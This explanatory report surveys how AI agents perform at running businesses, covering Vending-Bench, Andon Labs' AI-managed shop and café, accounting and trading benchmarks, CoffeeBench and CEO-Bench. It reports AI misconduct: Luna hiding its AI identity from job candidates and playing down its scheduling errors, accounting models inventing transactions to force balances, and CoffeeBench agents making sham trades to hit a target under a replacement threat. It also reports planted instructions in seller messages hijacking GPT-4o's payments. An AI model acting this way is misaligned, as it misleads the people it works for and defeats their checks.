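The game has no maximum score. When Andon Labs released the second version, it calculated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in a year. The other 63 days presumably leave time to find suppliers and learn what sells. Epoch AI says a strong human strategy could reach this figure, and concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance.

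The calculation doesn't fully support that conclusion. The simulation's designers calculated the $63,000 knowing how its customers behave, which a player has to learn by trial and error. The one person who played the first version was a beginner and made about $5 a day. An experienced shopkeeper would surely do better with a whole year and some practice, but we can't tell from the calculation whether they would make $20,000 or $60,000. The estimate is more useful as evidence that scores well above the current ones are possible.

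The table compares the scores of leading models with this estimate. Each score is an average over several runs.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |

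Gemini 3 Pro was the best model when the benchmark launched in November 2025, as Sherwood News' *gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* reported at the time. Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 by early August 2026, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two GPT-6 models followed in September. In the most recent scores, from mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon is about $970 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

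The top score therefore tripled in a year. Gemini 4 Carbon's profit comes to about $44 a day, compared with about $14 for Gemini 3 Pro and $206 for the hypothetical good player. Some companies' models improved much faster than the leaders did. xAI's Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money and ended the simulated year with $35, but Grok 4.5 finished with $3,887, Grok 4.6 with $9,047 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. This fits the suggestion that competence over long periods may develop quickly once it appears.

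### Reliability, cost and what the best models share

Reliability improved along with the averages. Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's score as $15,515 plus or minus $1,074. If one of Astra's runs had ended in bankruptcy, the margin would have been more than twice as wide, whether it represents the standard deviation or the standard error. So none of its runs can have collapsed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in 2025. The margins for other leading models range from $373 for GPT-5.6 Terra to $2,094 for Claude Opus 5. The wider margins make some rankings uncertain. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, differ by only $245, which could easily be luck.

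The models also cost little to run compared with what they earn. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $810 in fees to the model's developer with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Astra's fees would take about 5% of its profit. GPT-6 Sol gets 93% of Astra's score for about an eighth of the price, and its fees would take less than 1% of its profit. A real machine that earned as much would easily cover the agent's fees.

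Andon Labs finds that the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas the models of early 2025 became less active after four months. The top models also tend to get good prices from suppliers, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro already did this in 2025. It had a roughly accurate estimate of what a wholesaler should charge, and it kept bargaining or searching until it got a reasonable offer. Sherwood News describes OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which did relatively badly at the time, as apparently too trusting.

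The first of these traits is close to the long-term coherence that the original benchmark was designed to measure, while the second is a commercial skill. In 2025, a score mostly depended on whether the agent was still running its business after a few months. Now that the best agents reliably last the year, bargaining probably accounts for much of the difference between their scores. A rise from $11,000 to $16,000 may therefore be weak evidence of greater coherence, because an equally coherent agent could earn the extra money by buying its soda for less.

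### Newer models that earned less

A newer model does not always make more money. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, almost $2,000 less than Claude Opus 5. That gap is slightly smaller than the margin on Opus 5's own score, so it may be chance. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, less than half as much as Opus 5, which is harder to attribute to chance. The Fable models are the most capable that Anthropic offers to the general public, but Fable 5.1 fell just short of Gemini 3 Pro's score from the previous November.

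Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, did better but still ranked only twelfth in November 2026, with $9,628, less than Claude Opus 4.7 made. Andon Labs gave several reasons, according to 新智元. Fable 5.2 placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things. The model identified the simulation as a test and acted cautiously, but Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the explanation.

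In the soda example, paying 40% more would raise the cost of a can from $1.35 to $1.89, which by itself would cut the daily profit from $9.20 to $4.88. An agent could keep perfect records, never miss a delivery and still earn about half as much as a rival that haggles well. Fable 5.2's score is therefore poor evidence that it is less coherent than the models that scored higher. It does show that a model's general ability is an unreliable guide to how well it will run a business, at least without instructions or training that encourage it to act like a trader.

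The simulation also leaves out most of what it takes to grow a business. The agent receives one machine on a street that already has customers, so it never has to decide what sort of business to start or whether to open a second site. Most of the simulated shops that other researchers have built are similarly narrow. *AutoVend* surveys several of them. Merchant-Bench, StoreBench and Business Arena each cover a single online shop and RetailBench a single supermarket, while E-Commerce Bench covers four online stores with a shared warehouse. Starting from nothing looks much harder. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and look for real customers. All fifteen businesses on display in December 2026 were losing money, and none had made more than four sales.

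## What happened when AI managers rented premises and hired people?

Both managers opened their businesses, but both businesses then lost money. In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a gift shop in San Francisco and another, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Unlike the agents in Vending-Bench, Luna and Mona started with empty premises and had to plan a business, prepare the space and hire staff. They did most of this well, and had trouble mainly with routine work, such as ordering bread and scheduling shifts.

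### Luna opens a shop

The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of the city. The company put $100,000 in a bank account, gave an AI agent named Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, had email and a phone line, and could see the premises through security cameras.

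Luna decided to open a boutique, which it named Andon Market. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, it designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It also found contractors and painters, although the trade site RetailWire cites an NBC News report that it tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, mentions consignment deals, in which a shop usually pays its supplier only after an item sells. Such deals suit a new shop that doesn't yet know what its customers want.

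Luna was less careful with other stock. The New York Times reporter found four copies of a book about mushrooms, an imitation of Connect Four and many candles, which Luna kept ordering. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale. Some of the shop's T-shirts, hoodies and mugs showed only a circle because the smiley-face logo hadn't printed properly. Prices were high even for San Francisco, at $28 for a mug and $14 for a handful of pistachios.

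The goods had no price tags. To buy something, a customer had to pick up a telephone receiver and talk to Luna. This probably reduced the shop's sales, but Andon Labs chose it because it wanted people to experience paying an AI, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. An employee told Sources that customers most consistently used the call to ask for a discount.

### Hiring people and forgetting to schedule them

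Luna advertised jobs, held interviews of 5 to 15 minutes in which it did most of the talking, and made offers to about half the applicants. RetailWire reports that it didn't tell candidates it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that telling them would be confusing and put off good applicants. One employee told Sources that Luna revealed it was an AI only towards the end of the call, which she found jarring.

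Luna had a staff of three. It paid Felix Johnson $24 an hour and the other two $22, with no health benefits. When the New York Times asked about the difference, Luna said that Johnson had more experience. Johnson had long worked in retail, so the explanation was reasonable.

SFist (2026) reported that Luna then forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. Within two weeks, its scheduling errors had closed the shop for three days. In ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said that Luna wrote several messages playing down the mistake. Luna had impressed the founders with its employee handbook but failed to manage a rota for three people, which is much easier to write but has to be updated every week.

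Luna could also describe the shop's prospects sensibly. Thirteen days after the shop opened, Luna wrote in a post that novelty would bring people in only once, and that the shop would fail fast unless Luna was also good at choosing stock, pricing and dealing with suppliers. Around the same time, it forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely, and had already told reporters that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative.

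### How much the shop lost

By late April, the shop had lost $13,000, according to the New York Times. Other sources report $13,000 as the amount Luna spent, so the loss after sales may have been a little smaller.

In September, a reporter from the local news site SFGate visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the reporter's article. When the reporter tried to buy an Olipop soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Screens on the wall showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Sales were far below the cost of running the model.

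After the first two weeks, the balance fell by about $27,000 in 20 weeks, or $1,350 a week. That is much slower than in April, as expected once the opening costs had been paid. But the fall in the balance probably understates what the shop cost. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, almost as much as the total fall of $40,000, and that excludes wages, stock and model fees. Either sales covered nearly all of those other costs, which seems unlikely for an empty shop, or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account.

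Luna's shop needed to sell roughly $26,000 of goods a month to break even, assuming it charged twice what it paid for them and had one person working eight hours a day at $23 an hour. Wages for a 30-day month would be $5,520, and rent would bring fixed costs to $13,020. Excluding model fees, the shop would have to take in nearly $870 a day, equal to 31 of the $28 mugs.

A human shopkeeper might have failed there too. Andon Labs chose the premises, and nobody ran a second shop on the same terms for comparison. But Luna knew the rent, or could have asked, and was free to open any kind of business. Someone with retail experience would probably have done this calculation before stocking candles and board games.

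The latest figure for Luna, which now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, is hard to interpret. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, shows $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet without a label. If this is the remaining cash, the shop had been losing about $3,000 a week since SFGate's visit, more than twice as much as over the summer. If it is total sales since April, the shop took about $110 a day, roughly an eighth of what it needs by the calculation above. Both readings are bad for Luna, but only the first would mean that its losses were growing.

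### The worker who was late 17 times

In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had a smaller role in the dismissal than headlines suggested when they called it the first time an AI had fired a human.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna warned the worker several times and arranged extra training, but took no formal action. Eventually, as Stan recounts, Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* adds that Luna at first suggested only a formal warning and changed its recommendation after further guidance. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. According to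 Pirate Wires (2026), Luna had advised giving the worker the news in a conversation, which meant that a human had to do it.

Luna was asked to look up a rule and then consider whether a worker who had broken it 17 times was a good fit, which comes close to suggesting the answer. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether Luna would dismiss anyone unprompted. It is better evidence that Luna didn't notice a pattern that a simple tally would have shown within a few weeks. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. SFGate reports that the worker had also left their post during shifts and charged snacks to the shop's credit card, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

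People who worked for Luna mostly describe it as a pleasant manager that was easy to ignore. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". His dismissal didn't bother him, but Luna's failure to make money did. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. But Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. When it sent him to check something in the back, he sometimes stayed where he was to avoid leaving the sales floor unwatched.

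Other reactions were harsher. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes workers who found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, doubted that the shop had any clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. Marketing could explain why Andon Labs kept a loss-making shop open, but Luna's instructions were still to make a profit.

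### Mona opens a café

Andon Café opened in Stockholm's Vasastan district on 18 April 2026. Its manager, Mona, was an AI agent that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had about $21,000. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), the agent managed nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Andon Labs told it to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed.

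Mona set up contracts for electricity and internet and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating. It designed the menu, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn, interviewed candidates by phone and made them offers. It also opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Petersson told Lichtenberg, for an article in Fortune, that the café had passed a Swedish labour inspection. These are real achievements because the officials and wholesalers, unlike the staff who played Claudius's suppliers, had no reason to go easy on Mona.

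Mona then began ordering supplies, including 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. In the first week it also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

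Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the excess supplies on old orders dropping out of Mona's context window. That could explain the surplus of gloves, but not the eggs or the tomatoes, which were wrong the first time Mona ordered them. Mona either lacked information about the kitchen's equipment or didn't account for it before ordering.

Bread caused the most trouble. On some days Mona ordered too much, and on others it missed the order, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Some waste and some shortages are normal in a café, but having no bread at all because the manager forgot to order it is a mistake. Suppose a sandwich costs $3 to make and sells for $9. Each leftover sandwich loses $3, and each missed sale loses $6 in profit, so the best plan is to order enough bread to meet the whole demand on two days out of three and run out on the third.

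Mona also approved costs after receiving unsolicited emails from sellers, so a stranger could get money out of the café just by writing to it. This took much less effort than the journalists needed to ruin the newsroom vending machine.

Andon Labs later moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, after which Mona tended not to reorder at all instead of ordering too much. The new model is the most likely cause, though business had also slowed by then, so there was less need to reorder. The change is at least some evidence that Gemini's tendency to over-order was not the café's only problem. To order well, an agent has to compare its stock with what will sell before the next delivery, and neither model did this reliably.

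### Did business boom?

Early coverage of the café was contradictory. On 12 May, Landymore's article carried a headline about Mona driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

The café took in more than $5,700 over at most three and a half weeks after opening, or at least $235 a day. That is respectable for a small new café, but the business had already spent more than $16,000 of its original $21,000. Andon Labs hoped this was mostly the one-off cost of opening.

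Later figures support the harsher reading. Over two months, the café spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took about $9,000 in sales, so its sales didn't cover its supplies, let alone wages and rent. Opening costs may explain some of the $15,000, but they can't explain the fall in sales. If both sales figures count from opening day, the café took only about $3,300 between mid-May and mid-June, or roughly $90 a day, more than 60% below its earlier daily average.

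The likely reason is that the novelty wore off. In April, Euronews (2026) met customers who had come to see what a café with an AI manager was like, and people who visit out of curiosity seldom need to return. Luna's post had described the same danger for the San Francisco shop.

Trade had not recovered by the autumn. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, which is less than $80 a day if the average customer spends $8. On many days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings, because a café manager has to read messages from staff and suppliers all day, whether or not anyone buys coffee. Such fees matter much less in Vending-Bench, where the simulated customers keep coming.

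The café was still open in November, so Landymore's headline was premature. But the café had less than $5,000 left in May and was spending more than it earned, so Andon Labs has probably put in more money since.

### Setting up, running and choosing a business

Andon Labs had found the same strengths and weaknesses in the agents that ran its vending machines. It concluded in its 2025 safety report that they used tools effectively and handled smaller tasks well, but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement. That description still fits the agents running the shop and the café, which are bigger businesses with newer models.

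Most of the tasks in opening a business have a clear end and involve another party who wants them finished. A permit office sends back an incomplete form, or an electricity company asks for a missing signature, and such replies would remind Mona of an application it had forgotten. Daily operation offers fewer reminders. A wholesaler is unlikely to call if the café forgets to order bread, and no one outside the shop knows that Luna's rota is blank for Thursday. An agent needs its own records and habits for that work, and both agents were poor at keeping them.

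The agents did worst at strategy, and memory problems are a less convincing explanation for that. Luna never found a product that enough people wanted, and Mona never found a way to replace the curious customers of the first few weeks. Both had months to notice that sales were too low and try something different, such as new stock, lower prices or catering for offices. Luna did start a book club, a good idea on a small scale. But when SFGate's reporter visited in September, the shop still sold much the same mixture of games, paperbacks and snacks as in April.

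### What people did behind the scenes

Luna and Mona had more help than "AI-run" suggests. Andon Labs found the premises, signed the leases and provided the money. Its staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*. Andon Labs is also the legal employer of everyone in the San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends only on Luna's judgement. This protection is sensible, but it means Luna has never had to handle some of the hardest parts of being an employer, such as finding the money for wages in a bad month.

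Employees corrected many of the agents' errors before they did any harm. The baristas stopped Mona from putting eggs in the oven, and the clerks decided which of Luna's instructions to follow. Good staff do this for human managers too, but these corrections made the agents look more competent than they were. Helping Mona put some strain on the Stockholm baristas, who received its messages at all hours, as Pulse's *Inside the Stockholm Cafe Managed Entirely by Gemini* reports.

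People outside the two businesses also did unpaid work. Mona drew a sketch for a police permit, which an official had to assess, and sent emails marked "EMERGENCY". Willison objected that the people who had to deal with these had never agreed to take part in an experiment. The café's accounts don't include the time they spent on Mona's mistakes.

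## How do agents handle accounts, investments, trades and shared resources?

How well agents do depends on the resource. They can bargain for people over second-hand goods, and the best ones make a profit running simulated companies. They still can't close a company's monthly accounts reliably, and there is little evidence that they can invest well. Some of these jobs also have a clearer standard than shopkeeping, since an accountant can work out the right balance for a ledger but nobody knows how much Luna's shop should have earned.

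### Closing the books

At the end of each month, accountants close a company's books by recording every transaction, putting it in the right category and checking that the balances agree with outside evidence such as bank statements. In 2025 Penrose, a vendor of AI accounting software, tested whether language models could do this. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, gave them a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models closed the books one month at a time, and Penrose compared their balances with a certified accountant's.

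Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, later in the year. Adding another 1% every month would have led to an error of only about 12% by December, so the models' work probably got worse during the year. They sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, then struggled to correct the entries. Mistakes carried forward because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances.

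Some models also forced the totals to match. Suppose the bank statement shows $50,000 and the books show $50,700 because the model missed a $700 software bill. The model should look for the bill. If it invents a $700 travel expense instead, the check passes, but the books now contain a false entry, and the totals will stop matching if the real bill is later recorded. In an account quoted by readers on frontpage, a mirror of the Hacker News forum, Penrose reported that models invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones to close such gaps, even though their instructions explicitly forbade it. One reader replied that human bookkeepers often make balancing entries too. An invented expense is worse than a labelled balancing entry, though, because it hides the gap from the next accountant.

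AccountingBench covered only one company, and Penrose benefits if customers conclude that general-purpose models can't do accounting by themselves. A newer test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), also comes from vendors. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-written data, built it with the finance software company Ramp. The test gave nine models 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies. Experts wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and the top model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of them.

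Consistency was much worse. Each model tried every task eight times, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most consistent, got only 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. For 58% of the tasks, no model got everything right on any attempt. These scores probably understate how well the models would do at ordinary bookkeeping, because Mercor chose companies whose tasks had already proved hard for three leading models. The test also doesn't measure whether errors still accumulate over a year, because each task is independent of the others.

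Benchek and colleagues classified 74 poor attempts by the three best models. Most failed because of reasoning errors, and none failed mainly because of tool use. Fable 5, for example, treated a report by a charity's program director as written permission from a donor, and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In seven cases a model worked out or found the right information and then dropped or contradicted it. A scaffold modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points. Better tools seem to have helped Anthropic's office shop much more. Showing an agent what it paid for a can of cola removes most of the difficulty of pricing it, but no similar display can settle whether a donor has given permission, which may explain the difference.

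### Seventeen days of trading

In October 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrencies without human input. The contest, Alpha Arena, tested whether a language model could trade systematically "with minimal guidance", in the words of Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The balances below are from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

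| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Sources differ slightly on the losses. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%.

The contest lasted 17 days, which is too short to separate skill from luck. Suppose each account rises or falls by about 5% on a typical day for reasons unrelated to skill. Over 17 days, chance alone would typically produce a gain or loss of about 21%, which is 5% times the square root of 17. If six traders with no skill made independent bets, the best of them would match Qwen's return about 60% of the time. Under the same assumption, losses of over 40% are harder to explain by chance. But the models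 traded in the same market at the same time, so a few bad days could have hurt several of them at once.

According to *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain*, Nof1 agreed that short-term returns may reflect randomness and planned a longer second season with several prompts per model. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* gives some idea of how stable the ranking is. In that test, agents traded currencies in live markets for six weeks. Qwen was again among the leaders and Claude again lost money. But DeepSeek, second in Alpha Arena, had one of the larger losses, and GPT, last in Alpha Arena, roughly broke even. Qwen's second good result is mild evidence of skill, though the market was different and the model versions may have been too.

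### Bargaining for other people

Agents do better when they only have to agree on a price for something the person they represent already wants to buy or sell. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a week-long market for 69 employees. Each employee got a budget of $100 and, in a short interview, told Claude what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

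Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, differences of 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

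People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice that it bargained worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices. So an owner can't easily tell when an agent is bargaining badly, and better instructions may not help.

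The agents made some odd mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, while arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home. Both mistakes were harmless here, but the market was an easy one because the participants were colleagues trading cheap goods and had little reason to cheat.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested agents in a less friendly market, a simulation in which 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses such as restaurants. Leading models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. Some also fell for manipulation. Malicious sellers could redirect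 all of GPT-4o's payments to themselves by planting instructions in their messages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Software that collects several offers before showing any to the agent might easily fix the bias towards first offers, but resistance to fraud probably has to come mostly from the model.

### Shared fish and shared customers

An agent can do well in a market by looking after its own interests, but doing the same with a shared resource can ruin everyone. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a fishing lake for a year. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons.

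If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the group can catch 50 tons every month, or 600 in a year. If each catches 12 instead, the first month leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents catch everything that is left. Their total catch is 160 tons. The lake empties just as fast if four agents catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 20.

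Most of the 15 models failed at this or at two similar games about grazing and pollution. Even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of its runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These models are now several generations old, so the survival rates are mainly of historical interest.

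In a newer test, firms compete for the same customers. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight firms in one simulated market for 500 days, each starting with $500,000 in cash. Each firm's agent sets its prices, stock, advertising and research spending once a week. Customers make a limited number of purchases each day, so a firm that advertises more takes some of its extra sales from rivals. Most firms lost money, and only three models made a profit on average: GPT-6 Astra ($116,940), GPT-5.6 Sol ($98,440) and Qwen 3.8 Max ($8,040). The other five models did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules.

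Yan and colleagues measured each agent's effect on its rivals by rerunning the market with the fixed-rule program in the agent's place. Astra and Sol earned similar profits, but each rival was about $50,000 better off with Astra in the market than with the program, and about $32,000 worse off with Sol. Sol spent heavily on advertising and capacity to win customers, whereas Astra kept cutting stock and capacity it didn't need. Astra's score depended only on its own firm, so it may have helped its rivals simply by competing less fiercely rather than by cooperating. The comparison covers only three versions of the market, and in one of them the firms' combined result was better with Sol than with the program.

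### Building a start-up

CEO Arena's firms begin with a market to sell to, but *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives each agent $1 million and 500 days to build a subscription software company from zero customers. The agent has to infer what customers want and how satisfied they are from sales records, cancellations and social media posts, while competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

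Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. None of the other 13 models finished any run with more money than it started with. But each model had three attempts, and Sol went bankrupt in two of them, while Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each went bankrupt in one. An investor who backs many companies might accept those odds, since Sol's one success would more than cover its two failures, but they are much worse for anyone who depends on one particular company surviving.

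Sol and Opus 4.8 also had no customers left at the end of their best runs. Both grew quickly, then let their customers go and kept the cash. That may be sensible when only the final bank balance counts, but it doesn't keep a business going. Fable 5 still had a working business in the final week, with a smaller but steadier group of customers.

A program with fixed prices and a few simple spending rules made $15.8 million, more than any model. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of the rules in the simulator and reported the best one, while the agents had to learn the market as they went. Still, the result shows that an agent could have beaten every model without a brilliant strategy, by finding a good simple plan early and sticking to it.

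### A coffee supply chain

In the most recent of these tests, agents trade with each other at every stage of a supply chain. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026, revised in November) simulates two farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, which starts with $7,000 in cash. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms.

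The roaster buys green beans, roasts them and sells them to the retailers. Green beans keep for 60 days and roasted ones for 21, so overbuying is costly. One farm delivers reliably. The other produces more cheaply but often delivers late or sends too little, and the agent has to find this out for itself. It must also prepare for bad weather at the farms and a festival that raises demand. Every command takes half an hour of a ten-hour working day, even checking the stock. The table gives each model's average over three runs.

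| Roaster's manager | Net income | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% |
| Fixed-rule program | $3,163 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

Sonnet 5.5 won largely by bargaining. It offered farmers an average of 15% less than their asking price and paid about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. Much of its lead therefore came at the farms' expense. Trading with copies of itself may also have helped it predict how they would respond. Even so, it earned only about half of Sugiura and colleagues' optimistic estimate of what was possible.

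The models also organized their work differently. Astra wrote a trading program that could accept good offers, pay bills when they fell due and list unsold stock, and it issued more than half of its commands through this program. Opus 5.5 kept a careful memo of debts, cash forecasts and tasks for the next day, but earned only about a third as much as the leaders. Astra's method has an advantage for long jobs, because the program pays every bill on time without the model having to remember.

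Sugiura and colleagues then pressured both roasters by telling them they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, more than any model had managed without a target. Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, although consumers would pay at most about $30. Each firm could then record $30,000 of revenue without gaining anything. Sonnet 5.5, running the other roaster, refused because the trade had no economic substance. Kimi K3.1 Pro and a second copy of Astra each made such a trade in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in two.

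Astra adapted the scheme when the target was profit. Two copies each took a kilogram of green coffee that had cost about $7 and sold it to the other for $12,000. Each recorded the sale as profit and listed the kilogram it had bought as stock worth $12,000. One then refused real orders from retailers, because roasting more coffee would have used up the overpriced kilogram and turned its $12,000 price into an expense.

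The instructions made this kind of behavior more likely, since they said only the target mattered and left the method entirely to the agent. Adding one sentence that forbade fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades. Managerial skill didn't predict honesty here, as the best manager refused the scheme and the second best proposed it.

### Which jobs agents do reliably

Agents are most dependable at small trades where the owner sets the limits and nobody tries to cheat. The strongest models are also becoming dependable at running a simulated firm that already has a product and buyers. Astra never went bankrupt in its 24 CEO Arena results, and its profits in CoffeeBench varied little from run to run. Most other models can't yet run such a firm consistently, and even the strongest sometimes bankrupt a company they have to build from nothing. Investment tests have been too short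 to identify a reliable model.

Agents fail most clearly at accounting, even though a single accounting task is much shorter than running a business for a year. This is probably because accounts leave little room for error. A roaster can sell one batch too cheaply and still have a profitable month, but one invented expense makes a ledger wrong until someone corrects it.

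## What do groups of agents achieve with an open-ended goal?

Groups of agents can turn a one-sentence goal into a lot of work, but little of it reaches people outside the group. The best evidence comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. They raised about $2,000 in 2025, and much more capable models raised $510 when they tried again in 2026. In a few trials, one agent working alone usually did about as well as the whole village.

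### How the village works

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, started the village in April 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in the group chat, so in principle it can do anything a person can do at a computer. The organizers set a new goal every one to four weeks, such as "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". Vending-Bench gives an agent a single measure of success, its final balance, but agents in the village usually have to work out what the goal requires, who should do what and when to stop.

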